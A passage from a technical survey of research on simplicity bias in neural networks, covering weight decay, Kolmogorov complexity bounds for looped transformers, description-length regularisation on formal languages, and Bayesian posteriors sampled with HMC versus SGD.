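With a = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With a = 0.9, functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 0, even though each is 2⁹⁰ times less likely. The value of a depends on how one measures complexity, and Lempel-Ziv values are not exactly in bits, so the value of 0.38 fitted in 2018 can't be compared with these. Measuring the total probability at each level directly is a better test. This probability was nearly the same at every level for σ_w = 1 and concentrated on complex functions for σ_w = 8.

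Image classifiers followed the same pattern. Tanh networks of width 200 learned from 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and their test error rose with both σ_w and depth. Complexity here meant the share of images whose label can change when the pixels change slightly.

These experiments are good evidence that the spread of the weights can decide whether a tanh network generalises. They are weaker evidence about weight decay, because the researchers varied the distribution of the starting weights, not a penalty during training. The two are equivalent only if training behaves approximately like sampling from the Bayesian posterior, which a later section discusses. Also, although large weights destroyed the preference for simple functions, the researchers could not make that preference much stronger than it was at σ_w = 1.

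### The architecture sets the preferred complexity

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, argue that each architecture prefers some level of complexity, which may be low or high, and that networks have no general preference for simplicity. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs and evaluated them on a grid, so that each function became a greyscale picture. They measured each picture's complexity by the frequencies of the waves needed to build it, the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and how much Lempel-Ziv compression shrank it.

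ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth and however large their weights. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. Other components mattered too:

| Component | Effect on random networks |
|---|---|
| Extra width | None |
| Residual connections | Very low complexity at any depth, for all types of unit |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's values to mean 0 and variance 1) | Removes the effect of weight size, for all types of unit |
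| Gating (multiplying a layer's values by other values computed from the same input) | Higher complexity, increasing with weight size and depth, even with ReLUs |

In the second-last row, the network has layer normalisation, and the size of the weights has almost no influence on how complex a random function is, even with tanh units. The ReLU scaling argument does not apply to the last row, because the gates in these experiments used an S-shaped function, so multiplying the weights by a constant does not simply multiply the output.

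As an extreme case, Teney and colleagues built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each wave. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. One can train it by gradient descent like any other network, but it generalises so badly that they call it practically useless.

A preference for simplicity can also hurt generalisation. In one test, the network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and must decide whether the remainder when their sum is divided by M is at most M/2. With a smaller M, the answer alternates faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly each time, but generalised only when M was 10, not when it was 7 or 4. Some networks with other units solved all three versions if the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant, which has the same effect as larger weights. The best constant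 increased as the task got harder. Some types of unit failed with any constant, so matching the network's preferred complexity to that of the target helps but is not enough.

The pattern extends to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. GPT-2 with random weights produced fairly compressible sequences of tokens. Scaling up the values after layer normalisation made the sequences more complex, and so did replacing the standard units with tanh or sine units.

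### A network whose weight norm is the length of a formula

In all of these experiments, the link between weight size and simplicity is empirical. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, constructs a network in which the link is exact. It has n binary inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units, and first-layer weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit represents an "and" of some inputs and negated inputs. A weight of 1 on xⱼ means xⱼ must be true, −1 means it must be false, and 0 means it doesn't matter. The bias is fixed at 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1, so the unit outputs 1 if all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The output layer takes the "or" of the hidden units, and a final switch can negate the result.

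A setting of the weights is therefore a logical formula. Every non-zero weight has a square of 1, so the squared norm of the first layer is the number of conditions in the formula. The smallest squared norm with which the network can compute a function f is the length of the shortest such formula for f, which we can call K(f). For the function that copies one input, K = 1. For k-parity, which is true when an odd number of k chosen inputs are true, K = k2^(k−1), which is 32 for four inputs and 448 for seven.

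Now draw each first-layer weight uniformly from −1, 0 and 1. Weight decay multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−λ‖w‖²). If S is the training data and only functions that fit S perfectly are allowed, the posterior probability of such a function f is

P_λ(f|S) ∝ Σ P(w) exp(−λ‖w‖²), summed over all w that compute f

Without decay, the same sum gives P₀(f|S), up to a constant. Dividing one by the other gives

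P_λ(f|S) ∝ P₀(f|S) × (average of exp(−λ‖w‖²) over the weights that compute f)

This much is exact. Mingard then assumes that the smallest norm dominates the sum and that the second layer contributes little to the norm, and replaces the average with exp(−λK(f)):

P_λ(f|S) ≈ P₀(f|S) exp(−λK(f)) / constant

On this reading, weight decay adds a second preference for short formulas to the one already in the prior.

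The last step needs more than the stated assumption. For the average to be close to exp(−λK(f)), most of the weight settings that compute f must have a norm close to K(f), and in this network they don't. Take seven inputs and 128 hidden units, the size Mingard used for training. To compute 4-parity, every unit that isn't empty must include all four relevant inputs, since a shorter condition would also be true for some wrong inputs. The other three inputs are free, and on average two of them have a non-zero weight. A typical setting thus has about six non-zero weights per unit. The same kind of counting gives:

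| Function | K(f) | Typical squared norm of the first layer without decay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | about 600 |
| Copy of one input | 1 | about 640 |
| 4-parity | 32 | about 760 |

When λ is very small, the typical norm matters rather than K(f). When λ is large, the smallest norm dominates, but the number of ways to write the shortest formulas into the hidden units replaces P₀(f|S). Mingard's expression combines a factor from each case. Decay favours the simpler of these three functions in both cases, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but the expression does not reliably predict the size of the effect.

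The counting also explains why some functions with short formulas have tiny prior probabilities. A hidden unit with random weights is compatible with "copy one input" about a third of the time and with 4-parity about a tenth of the time. All 128 units have to be compatible at once, so the prior probability is around 10⁻⁶¹ for copying one input and below 10⁻¹²⁸ for 4-parity. The constant function comes up in about 94% of draws, because 128 random conditions together usually cover every input. Mingard proves more generally that parity functions are much less probable than typical functions with equally short formulas.

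### Parity with and without decay

Mingard tested the effect of decay by training this network on k-parity with seven inputs, using 16 to 96 of the 128 possible examples. Gradient descent doesn't work with such weights, so the main method was a random search that samples from the posterior.

| Target | No decay (λ = 0) | Decay (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-parity | Learned with enough data | Perfect after 64 examples |
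| 2- to 4-parity | Learned with enough data | Better accuracy on new inputs |
| 5-parity | Not reliably learned | No clear gain |
| 6- and 7-parity | Never better than chance | No clear gain |

On 4-parity, the network with weight decay reached 100% accuracy on new inputs, and its weights exactly matched the shortest formula, which has eight "ands" of four inputs each. Up to 4-parity, the network did almost as well as a program that searches exhaustively for the shortest formula consistent with the data.

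With the reported decay factor of exp(−0.01) per non-zero weight, the search would accept an unnecessary weight 99% of the time, and the norm would stay in the hundreds. In the experiment the norm fell far below that, so the effective penalty was probably much stronger than reported, perhaps because the factor of 1,000 that Mingard applied to the training error also multiplied the penalty.

Mingard explains the failures beyond 4-parity by the length of the shortest formula, which is so long that decay can no longer make up for the tiny prior probability. For 7-parity, we can also show that decay of any strength favours a wrong function, because some wrong function that fits the data has a smaller norm. A formula can always fit the training data by listing the examples with the rarer label, using seven conditions for each. With 96 training examples, this takes at most 48 × 7 = 336 conditions,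 while the true function needs 448.

More training data made accuracy on 7-parity worse. Flipping any one bit of the input changes the correct answer, so a rule that gives similar inputs the same answer is wrong about the neighbours of its training examples, the inputs that differ from them by one bit. With more training examples, more of the remaining inputs are such neighbours.

Weight decay clearly favours simple functions in this network, but this depends on restricting the weights to −1, 0 or 1. Under that restriction, the only way to reduce the norm is to remove conditions from the formula. An ordinary ReLU classifier can instead shrink all its weights without changing any label. Mingard acknowledges the gap between discrete and ordinary networks, and presents the model as a small test case that one can analyse completely.

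### Does the result depend on the measure of simplicity?

A natural objection to this line of work is that the researchers choose what counts as simple. Lempel-Ziv complexity, for example, depends on the order of the inputs. Shuffling the 128 inputs turns a regular row of answers into an irregular one, although the function is the same. Mingard and colleagues reply that the standard order is easy to describe, while a scrambled order would take many bits to specify, and these bits ought to count towards the complexity.

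Their main reply is that other measures give similar results. They compared Lempel-Ziv complexity with lopsidedness and with a measure based on logical formulas. The details differed, but under all three measures, the functions of networks with σ_w = 8 looked much more like random functions than those of networks with σ_w = 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues had also found the correlation between probability and simplicity with several measures. The three measures in *Neural Redshift* also agreed closely.

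The agreement between measures is good evidence that the results are not an artefact of one compression algorithm, but it is less convincing for individual functions. Parity has a very short program but one of the longest possible formulas in Mingard's network, so whether a network that rarely computes parity is biased against complexity depends on the measure. The agreement also comes mostly from small functions. As of 2023, Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for image datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10. Teney and colleagues found that different types of unit produce visibly different patterns at the same measured complexity, so even a reliable complexity score leaves out much of a network's bias towards some functions over others.

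## Whether a small weight norm means a short description

In Mingard's network with weights −1, 0 and 1, the smallest norm is the length of a logical formula. By that measure, parity is among the most complex functions, although a short program can compute it by looping through the inputs. Musat proves that for networks that can loop, the smallest weight norm tracks the length of the shortest program.

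The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers again and again to its own output. The row of positions it works on grows by one at every step, so it never runs out of memory. It can output a symbol at any step, and a dedicated output tells it when to stop. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed number δ and lies between −M and M. If δ is 0.01, a weight can be 0.03 but not 0.035. The theorem is

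min ‖w‖²/δ² ~ K(f)/log₂K(f)

The minimum is over all looped transformers that compute f, whatever their size, and K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

### From a network to a program

One half of the proof turns a network with a small norm into a short program. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero does nothing, so we can delete it. At most about N units remain, so each weight matrix has at most about N rows and N columns.

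The program lists the non-zero weights row by row. Stating how many are in each row takes a number of bits proportional to N. Stating the column of each one takes log₂N bits, so the columns take N log₂N bits in total. The values add only a number of bits proportional to ‖w‖²/δ². A simulator of fixed length then runs the listed network.

Each non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so N is at most s = ‖w‖²/δ². The program then has at most s log₂ s bits plus a term proportional to s. A function with no short program therefore can't be computed by a network with a small norm.

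The same count gives a bound on generalisation error, because few networks have short descriptions. If δ = 1 and a network with squared norm 1,000 fits all its training examples and always halts, the main term of Musat's bound on its error rate is about 10,000 divided by the number of examples, regardless of how many weights the network has. For a million examples, that is 1%.

### From a program to a network

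The other half stores an n-bit program in the weights. Musat encodes the program in the positions of the non-zero weights, because storing one bit per weight would take too many of them. A single non-zero entry in a 1,000-by-1,000 table can be in a million places, so its position carries about 20 bits. A b-by-b table with k non-zero entries has at least (b²/k)ᵏ possible patterns. With a suitable b, each non-zero entry carries about log₂n bits, so about n/log₂n entries are enough to store the program.

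The network also has to read the table. A row counter and a column counter step through it, and a ReLU unit returns the entry they point to, which the network writes into its memory. After the last entry, a fixed part of the network that simulates a universal computer runs the stored program. The number of weights the counters need is proportional to b and becomes negligible compared with n/log₂n as n grows.

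It becomes negligible very slowly. With the sizes used in the proof, a program of a million bits needs about 375,000 non-zero table entries instead of 50,000. Many of the counters' weights also have size 1, while the table entries have size δ. If δ = 1/256, one counter weight adds as much to the squared norm as 65,536 table entries. The table then dominates the norm only when the program's length in bits is a number with nearly 180,000 digits. A more efficient construction might do better, but the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. Even in the limit, it doesn't determine which of two functions with nearly equal complexity has the smaller norm.

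### Why the choice of norm doesn't matter

Musat's theorem holds for the sum of |w|ᵖ for any p ≥ 1, with δᵖ in place of δ². This is surprising because the choice of p matters a great deal when weights are real-valued. Splitting a weight into several smaller ones lowers the sum of squares but not the sum of absolute values, so an L2 penalty tends to spread a value over many small weights instead of removing weights.

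On a grid, weights can't be split into pieces smaller than δ. Once a weight has size δ, the only way to reduce its contribution to the norm is to set it to zero. In Musat's construction, nearly all the non-zero weights already have size δ in the limit, so for every p the penalty is about δᵖ times the number of non-zero weights. The L2 penalty therefore effectively counts non-zero weights, which it normally doesn't. Mingard's network relies on the same effect with δ = 1.

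### Weight decay and Solomonoff's prior

Short programs matter because of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal about prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem it addresses with a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0, but only because they already prefer some functions to others.

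Solomonoff's universal prior comes from running random bits as programs, so a program of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ). The resulting predictions are not computable, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that their total loss exceeds that of any computable method by at most a constant that depends on the method.

Musat compares weight decay with a MAP version of this idea, in which a function has prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)). The MAP estimate minimises

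C(f) = ℓ(f) + K(f)

where ℓ(f) is now the negative log-likelihood in bits. C(f) is the length of a message that first describes the function and then describes the data with its help. Weight decay minimises ℓ(f) plus λ times the smallest squared norm, which is about δ²K(f)/log₂K(f). Let C* be the length of the shortest possible message. Setting

λ = log₂C*/δ²

approximately cancels both δ² and the logarithm. Musat proves that the function at the global minimum then gives a message whose length, divided by C*, tends to 1 as the task becomes more complex. It need not be the same function as the MAP estimate, only one that compresses about as well. Nobody knows C* in advance, but a rough guess is enough. If C* is a million bits, a guess of two million changes λ by only 5%.

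How much this explains depends on what one thinks of Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg doubts that its success has anything to do with simplicity. The guarantee holds because the prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and one can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length. The prior also depends on the programming language, and for any particular sequence, two languages can give probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute simplicity and propose measuring program length relative to the information one already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* has a short description for anyone with a copy, because naming it is enough.

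### Random weights do not give random programs

The result about the global minimum does not carry over to the full prior. The calibrated penalty for a weight of size δ is λδ² = log₂C* bits, so under the corresponding prior such a weight is 1/C* times as probable as a weight of zero. Since a weight can have either sign, it is non-zero with probability about 2/C*.

If C* is again a million bits, Musat's construction needs a network with about 76 million weights, of which about 400,000 are non-zero. A random draw from the prior has only about 150 non-zero weights, scattered at random. A network can output something only if some internal value has both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output. By the bound in Musat's proof, the probability that a random draw outputs anything or halts, on any input at all, is at most 0.06%. The penalty gives excellent compression at its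 minimum, but almost every network drawn from the corresponding prior does nothing.

Musat proves a general version for independent, identically distributed weights as the network grows without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost every network outputs nothing. If that number goes to infinity, the probability that the norm is below any fixed value goes to zero. Solomonoff's prior gives every short program a fixed positive probability, so neither case matches it in the obvious way.

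The negative result is partial, because the networks in the second case have large norms but might still often compute simple functions. Musat leaves open whether they do, and also leaves open the case of priors that make the network's size random too.

Using the smallest norm directly as a prior over functions doesn't work either. Suppose each function of complexity K has probability proportional to β^(−K/log₂K) for some constant β. There are roughly 2ᴷ such functions, so once K exceeds β, their number grows faster than their probabilities shrink, and the total is infinite whatever β is.

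### Circuit size in residual networks

Musat's theorem requires looped networks and weights on a grid. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, requires neither and proves a looser result for residual networks with real-valued weights and a fixed number of layers. Jacot measures simplicity by circuit size. Since a circuit can only approximate a real-valued function, the measure is how fast the number of gates grows as the allowed error ε shrinks.

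The weight norm is not L2. In its simplest form it is

S(w) = Σᵢ |wᵢ| gᵢ

where gᵢ measures how strongly the output reacts to the weight wᵢ. The rigorous theorem uses a more complicated version. S measures how far one can prune the network. Suppose we delete connections at random and scale up the rest, so that the output stays right on average. Connections with a small |wᵢ|gᵢ can go most often. With the best deletion probabilities, about S²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε, however large the original network was. If S = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections. A circuit can imitate the pruned network with about as many gates, apart from logarithmic factors.

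In the other direction, a residual network can imitate a circuit by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers and OR with the maximum, both of which ReLU units can compute. But converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. If 1,000 gates are enough to compute a function, minimising S guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jacot suspects that this increase matters mainly for circuits with very irregular intermediate steps.

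S depends on a function's smoothness as well as its circuit size. A circuit can compute a jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0 by reading the sign of x. A ReLU network has to replace the jump with a steep slope, and S is at least as large as the slope.

Jacot proves that, under this approach, the cost of a sum of hard-to-approximate functions (those for which the number of gates grows faster than 1/ε²) is at most a constant times the sum of their costs. The L2 cost of deep networks lacks this property. Jacot hopes to use the property to prove that gradient descent finds small circuits, but has not yet done so. The theorem does not directly apply to ordinary weight decay, which in deep fully connected networks favours low bottleneck rank instead.

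### Starting from a perfect solution

Experiments on small formal languages suggest the opposite. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) covers strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The researchers hand-built a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that counts the letters and predicts the next symbol perfectly for strings of any length. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 different ways, using strings with up to 21 a's. The best of these first failed at 73 a's.

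Lan and colleagues then tested whether the perfect network minimises common training objectives. With an L1 or L2 penalty, networks near the perfect one had a lower objective than it did but made mistakes. They also tried a penalty on description length, measured by writing each weight as a fraction and counting the bits needed for its sign, numerator and denominator. A weight of 2/5, for example, takes 13 bits. With this penalty, the perfect network had the lowest objective in the region they searched, and a lower one than the best trained network.

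The reason is that the perfect network has large but simple weights. An LSTM controls its memory with S-shaped functions that get close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. To keep the count accurate, Lan and colleagues set many weights to 127 or 254. These numbers are short to write down, but L2 weight decay penalises the square of each weight, and the square of 127 is 16,129.

The L2 comparison is less informative than it looks, because the penalties were extremely strong. Even with the weakest, λ = 0.1, the objective was about 37,200 near the perfect network and 42 near the best trained network. A network with all its weights at zero, which gives the three possible symbols equal probability, scores about 1.1, so minimising the objective would favour it over both. For the perfect network to score lower than the all-zero one, λ would have to be below about two in a million.

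*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to six languages, including Dyck-1, which consists of correctly matched brackets, and Dyck-2, which has two kinds of brackets. Each search started with a recurrent network that already solved the task, either built by hand or found earlier. A genetic algorithm then made random changes and kept the networks with the best scores. In one experiment it could change the architecture as well as the weights, and in another only the weights and biases. The table shows how far the final loss on test strings was above the best possible value.

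| Language | L2, free architecture | Description length, free architecture | L2, fixed architecture | Description length, fixed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 10.7% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 21.3% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Nested additions | 1.4% | −0.4% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
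| Toy English | 21.0% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 0.8% |

The negative value is possible because the test set is finite. Fixing the architecture almost removed the L2 gap for the three languages that need only counting, and halved it for Dyck-2. This makes sense because an L2 penalty doesn't count units, so it does little to stop a search from adding them. But the gap grew for nested additions and toy English.

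The exact sizes of the larger gaps are unreliable. Many of the L2 networks, including both for Dyck-2, gave some correct symbol a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, and a different value would have changed the percentages. They also report only one random seed. Some of the starting networks came from earlier searches with the description-length objective, which gave that objective an advantage. The fairest comparisons are on nested additions and toy English, where they built the starting networks by hand. With a free architecture, the description-length search cut these networks to less than half their original length, and on toy English the resulting network still predicted much better than the one from the L2 search.

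### Small norm, long description

The norms that Abudy and colleagues report suggest that L2 failed in some cases because the bad networks had smaller norms, and in others because the penalty was too weak. For Dyck-2 with a free architecture, the L2 search selected a network with a squared norm of 36.0, while the description-length network had a squared norm of only 23.5. The second network had the smaller penalty, but the first fitted the training data better by 133 bits. The L2 objective would have ranked the description-length network first if λ had been above about 10.6. For Dyck-1, λ would have had to be above about 4.4.

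For the other four languages, no λ would have made the L2 objective prefer the description-length network, because the L2 network both fitted the training data better and had a smaller norm. On equal numbers of a's and b's, the L2 network had a squared norm of 2.9, compared with 15.0 for the description-length network, but it took 600 bits to describe, compared with 139.

A small weight can have a long description if its value is specified precisely. Abudy and colleagues compare the weights 0.1, which is 1/10, and 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. The second takes many more bits to write, but its L2 penalty is about a twentieth as large. In principle, a single weight between 0 and 1 can encode an entire training set in its digits, with a penalty below 1.

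Musat's theorem depends on the weights having fixed precision. On a grid, each weight has a fixed number of possible values, so storing more information takes more non-zero weights. With unlimited precision, the digits of a single weight could encode a whole program, and a fixed looped network could read the digits and run the program. The smallest norm would then stay below some constant however long the program was.

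The grid alone doesn't resolve the conflict, because Lan and colleagues' perfect LSTM has whole-number weights but a huge norm. The architecture also matters, since Musat's ReLU network counts exactly with weights of size 1.

Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from perfect networks, for the three languages where this was possible. Description length jumps as weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it, and they compared only L1, L2 and no penalty. The final gaps were:

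| Language | Before training | No penalty | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

L2 did worse than no penalty on all three. On the last two it also raised the training loss above the optimum, so the problem there was that the penalty shrank weights the solution needed, not that the network memorised. These runs show which way the weights drift but not where they would end up, because they hardly moved. On equal numbers of a's and b's, the squared norm fell from 719 to 708.

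Over the same run, the description length of the weights rose from 274 to about 5,600 bits, because gradient descent turned simple fractions into long decimals. It rose almost as much without a penalty. Most of the new digits probably make no difference to the predictions, so the rise doesn't show that the function became twenty times as complex. Hinton and van Camp's objection to codes that give every weight the same precision applies here. A fairer measure would round each weight as far as the predictions allow.

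### Which assumptions practical networks meet

Computers store weights with limited precision, which Musat gives as a reason for the grid. But they usually use floating-point numbers, which are much more finely spaced near zero. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, can represent values as small as about 10⁻³⁸. The smallest penalty on a non-zero weight is then about 10⁻⁷⁶, so L2 penalises a tiny weight practically no more than a zero. Networks whose weights are restricted to a few evenly spaced values, such as −1, 0 and 1, fit the assumption much better. Musat notes that others have trained large language models of this kind.

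A standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning also loops, because it feeds its output back in as input. If the text can be arbitrarily long, this can let the model compute anything a computer can. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped, constant-precision designs that can run any program. However, real models have limited context, and they use soft attention and rounded arithmetic, whereas Musat's construction uses hard attention and exact fractions.

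The least realistic assumption is that training finds the global minimum. An algorithm that always found the smallest-norm looped transformer for a given output would also compute a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity that grows without limit, which no algorithm can do. Gradient descent is an algorithm, so it can't always find the minimum, however long it runs.

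## Averaging over all weights, and how close SGD comes to it

Marginalisation is an easy integral for a network with two weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for an image classifier. Researchers instead draw a few hundred weight settings from the posterior and average their predictions. This takes far more computation than ordinary training, which raises the question of whether SGD finds similar functions anyway.

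### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample from the posterior over weights. HMC treats the negative log-posterior as a landscape and the weights as the position of a particle sliding over it. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that keeps the samples distributed according to the posterior. Every step requires the gradient over the whole training set.

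Their main network was a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each draw took about 70,000 steps, or roughly an hour on 512 specialised chips. They collected 720 draws from three separate chains, which required over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for SGD.

| Method | Accuracy on new images | Same label as HMC |
|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% |
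| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| HMC average | 89.6% | 94.0% (between chains) |

The comparison isolates the effect of averaging fairly well, because SGD and HMC used nearly the same weight prior. The researchers tuned the L2 penalty for SGD, and the best value corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, close to the 1/5 they used for HMC. The predictions still differ noticeably, and the HMC average is six percentage points more accurate than SGD.

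The SGD baseline is weak, however, because neither method used data augmentation (training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images). In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reached 92.2% with a similar network, ordinary SGD, augmentation and all 50,000 training images.

HMC's advantage comes from averaging, since its individual networks are worse than the ones SGD finds. HMC's networks fit the training data less closely, and their weights are large. For most weights, the spread across draws was close to the spread of the prior. If each of d weights keeps roughly its prior variance σ², a typical draw has a squared norm of about dσ², which is 50,000 for 250,000 weights and σ² = 1/5. The L2 penalty would pull such weights much closer to zero, but draws from the posterior stay large because far more of the volume lies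 further from zero.

Very small prior variances reduced accuracy, but a wide range of larger ones worked well, and every variance tested beat SGD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior makes each network overconfident, but that the networks disagree with one another, so their average is not overconfident. The ResNet also normalises the values in its layers, and a related kind of normalisation removed the effect of weight size in the random networks of Teney and colleagues.

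The shape of the prior mattered just as little. When the network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed distribution. The researchers conclude that the prior over functions depends more on the architecture than on the weight prior.

HMC is only guaranteed to sample from the posterior if it runs for long enough. The three chains matched on most predictions but not on all the weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) tested the same draws on corrupted images and found that accuracy differed by up to 8% between chains, clearly more than within a chain, so the chains had probably explored different parts of the posterior.

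### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network on film reviews, their posterior average predicted worse than a single SGD network. It improved when they sampled from a "cold" posterior, whose temperature T lies between 1 (the ordinary posterior) and 0 (the MAP estimate). Setting T to 0.1 counts every training example ten times and divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. On CIFAR-10, temperatures between 0.0001 and 0.1 were clearly better than 1. If the prior and the likelihood are right, no temperature should do better on average than T = 1, so either the prior or the likelihood was wrong, or the sampler was inaccurate.

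The sampler was related to HMC but used less compute. In tests on small networks, with data generated from the prior itself, it agreed closely with HMC, and both predicted best at T = 1.

Wenzel and colleagues therefore suspected the prior. They drew ResNet-20 weights from a standard Gaussian and ran the random networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network gave high probability to the same few classes for nearly every image, but those classes differed between networks. This is unsurprising given the kernel rule for deep ReLU networks, under which outputs for different images are highly correlated, so the class with the largest output for one image tends to have the largest output for others.

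These near-constant functions are about as simple as a classifier can be, and Wenzel and colleagues call the prior that produces them poor. The draws are not decisive evidence against the prior, though, because a constant function cannot fit the training labels, so the data rule it out. Predictions depend on the relative probabilities the prior gives to the functions that do fit, which random draws of this kind don't show. The cold posterior effect got stronger in wider and deeper networks, which again suggests a problem with the prior, but it persisted at every prior variance Wenzel and colleagues tried.

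Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation instead. They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using two kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

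Cooling the posterior raises accuracy by about four points with data augmentation and lowers it without. A likely reason is that the network trains on many altered copies of each image, while the likelihood counts each image only once. The posterior is then wider than the data justify, and cooling narrows it.

Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues also found that cooling helped. But HMC predicted best at T = 1 on those reviews. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with its default settings, even that code reached 85.5% at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported.

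A third explanation concerns the likelihood. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) points out that image benchmarks are curated. If a dataset keeps an image only when several people agree on its label, that one label should count as several labels' worth of evidence. The likelihood should then be raised to a power, which is nearly what cooling does. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) asks whether a prior that favours confident predictions could have the same effect as cooling.

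These explanations are compatible, and the debate was still open in 2024. But the case against the Gaussian weight prior is weaker than it seemed in 2020, because turning off data augmentation eliminated the effect on CIFAR-10 without any change to the prior.

### An input that is always zero

The posterior average can also do much worse than the MAP weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average beat the MAP network by more than five percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the MAP network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced such failures to weights that the training data do not determine.

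The MNIST digits provide a simple example. Some pixels near the edge are black, with value 0, in every training image. Let w be the weight from one of these pixels to a hidden unit. The unit receives w × 0 = 0 from the pixel, so w has no effect on the training loss, and the gradient of the data loss with respect to w is zero. With an L2 penalty, all that remains of the training step is the decay:

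w ← (1 − 2ηλ)w

If 2ηλ = 0.001, then 5,000 steps reduce w to 0.7% of its starting value, and further training takes it to zero.

To find the posterior, let v stand for all the other weights. The likelihood depends only on v, and the Gaussian prior treats w and v as independent, so

p(w, v|D) ∝ p(D|v) p(v) p(w)

The factor p(w) separates from the rest, so p(w|D) = p(w). w keeps its original Gaussian distribution, with variance σ², however many digits the network is trained on. The MAP estimate of w is zero, the peak of this Gaussian, while a posterior draw can come from anywhere in it.

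The difference has no effect on the training images, but it matters if a test image has noise near its edges. The noise doesn't affect the MAP network's output, whereas each posterior draw multiplies it by random weights. The MNIST experiments used σ² = 1/100. If 100 such pixels change from 0 to 1, the input to each first-layer hidden unit changes by the sum of 100 random weights, which has a standard deviation of 1.

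Averaging over many draws would cancel these changes in a linear model, but it does not here, because the ReLU keeps the positive changes and cuts off the negative ones. A unit whose input is 0 in the MAP network outputs 0 there, but 0.40 on average across the draws.

The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is constant in the training data. If two thermometers always agree in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The L2 penalty makes the two weights equal, but under the posterior their difference keeps its prior spread, so the output of a model sampled from the posterior may change sharply when the readings diverge. In the MNIST networks, the posterior distribution of weights along directions where the images hardly vary matched the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero.

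Small training sets leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, the MAP network reached 66.4% accuracy and the HMC average reached 53.4%. With 1,000, both reached about 90%.

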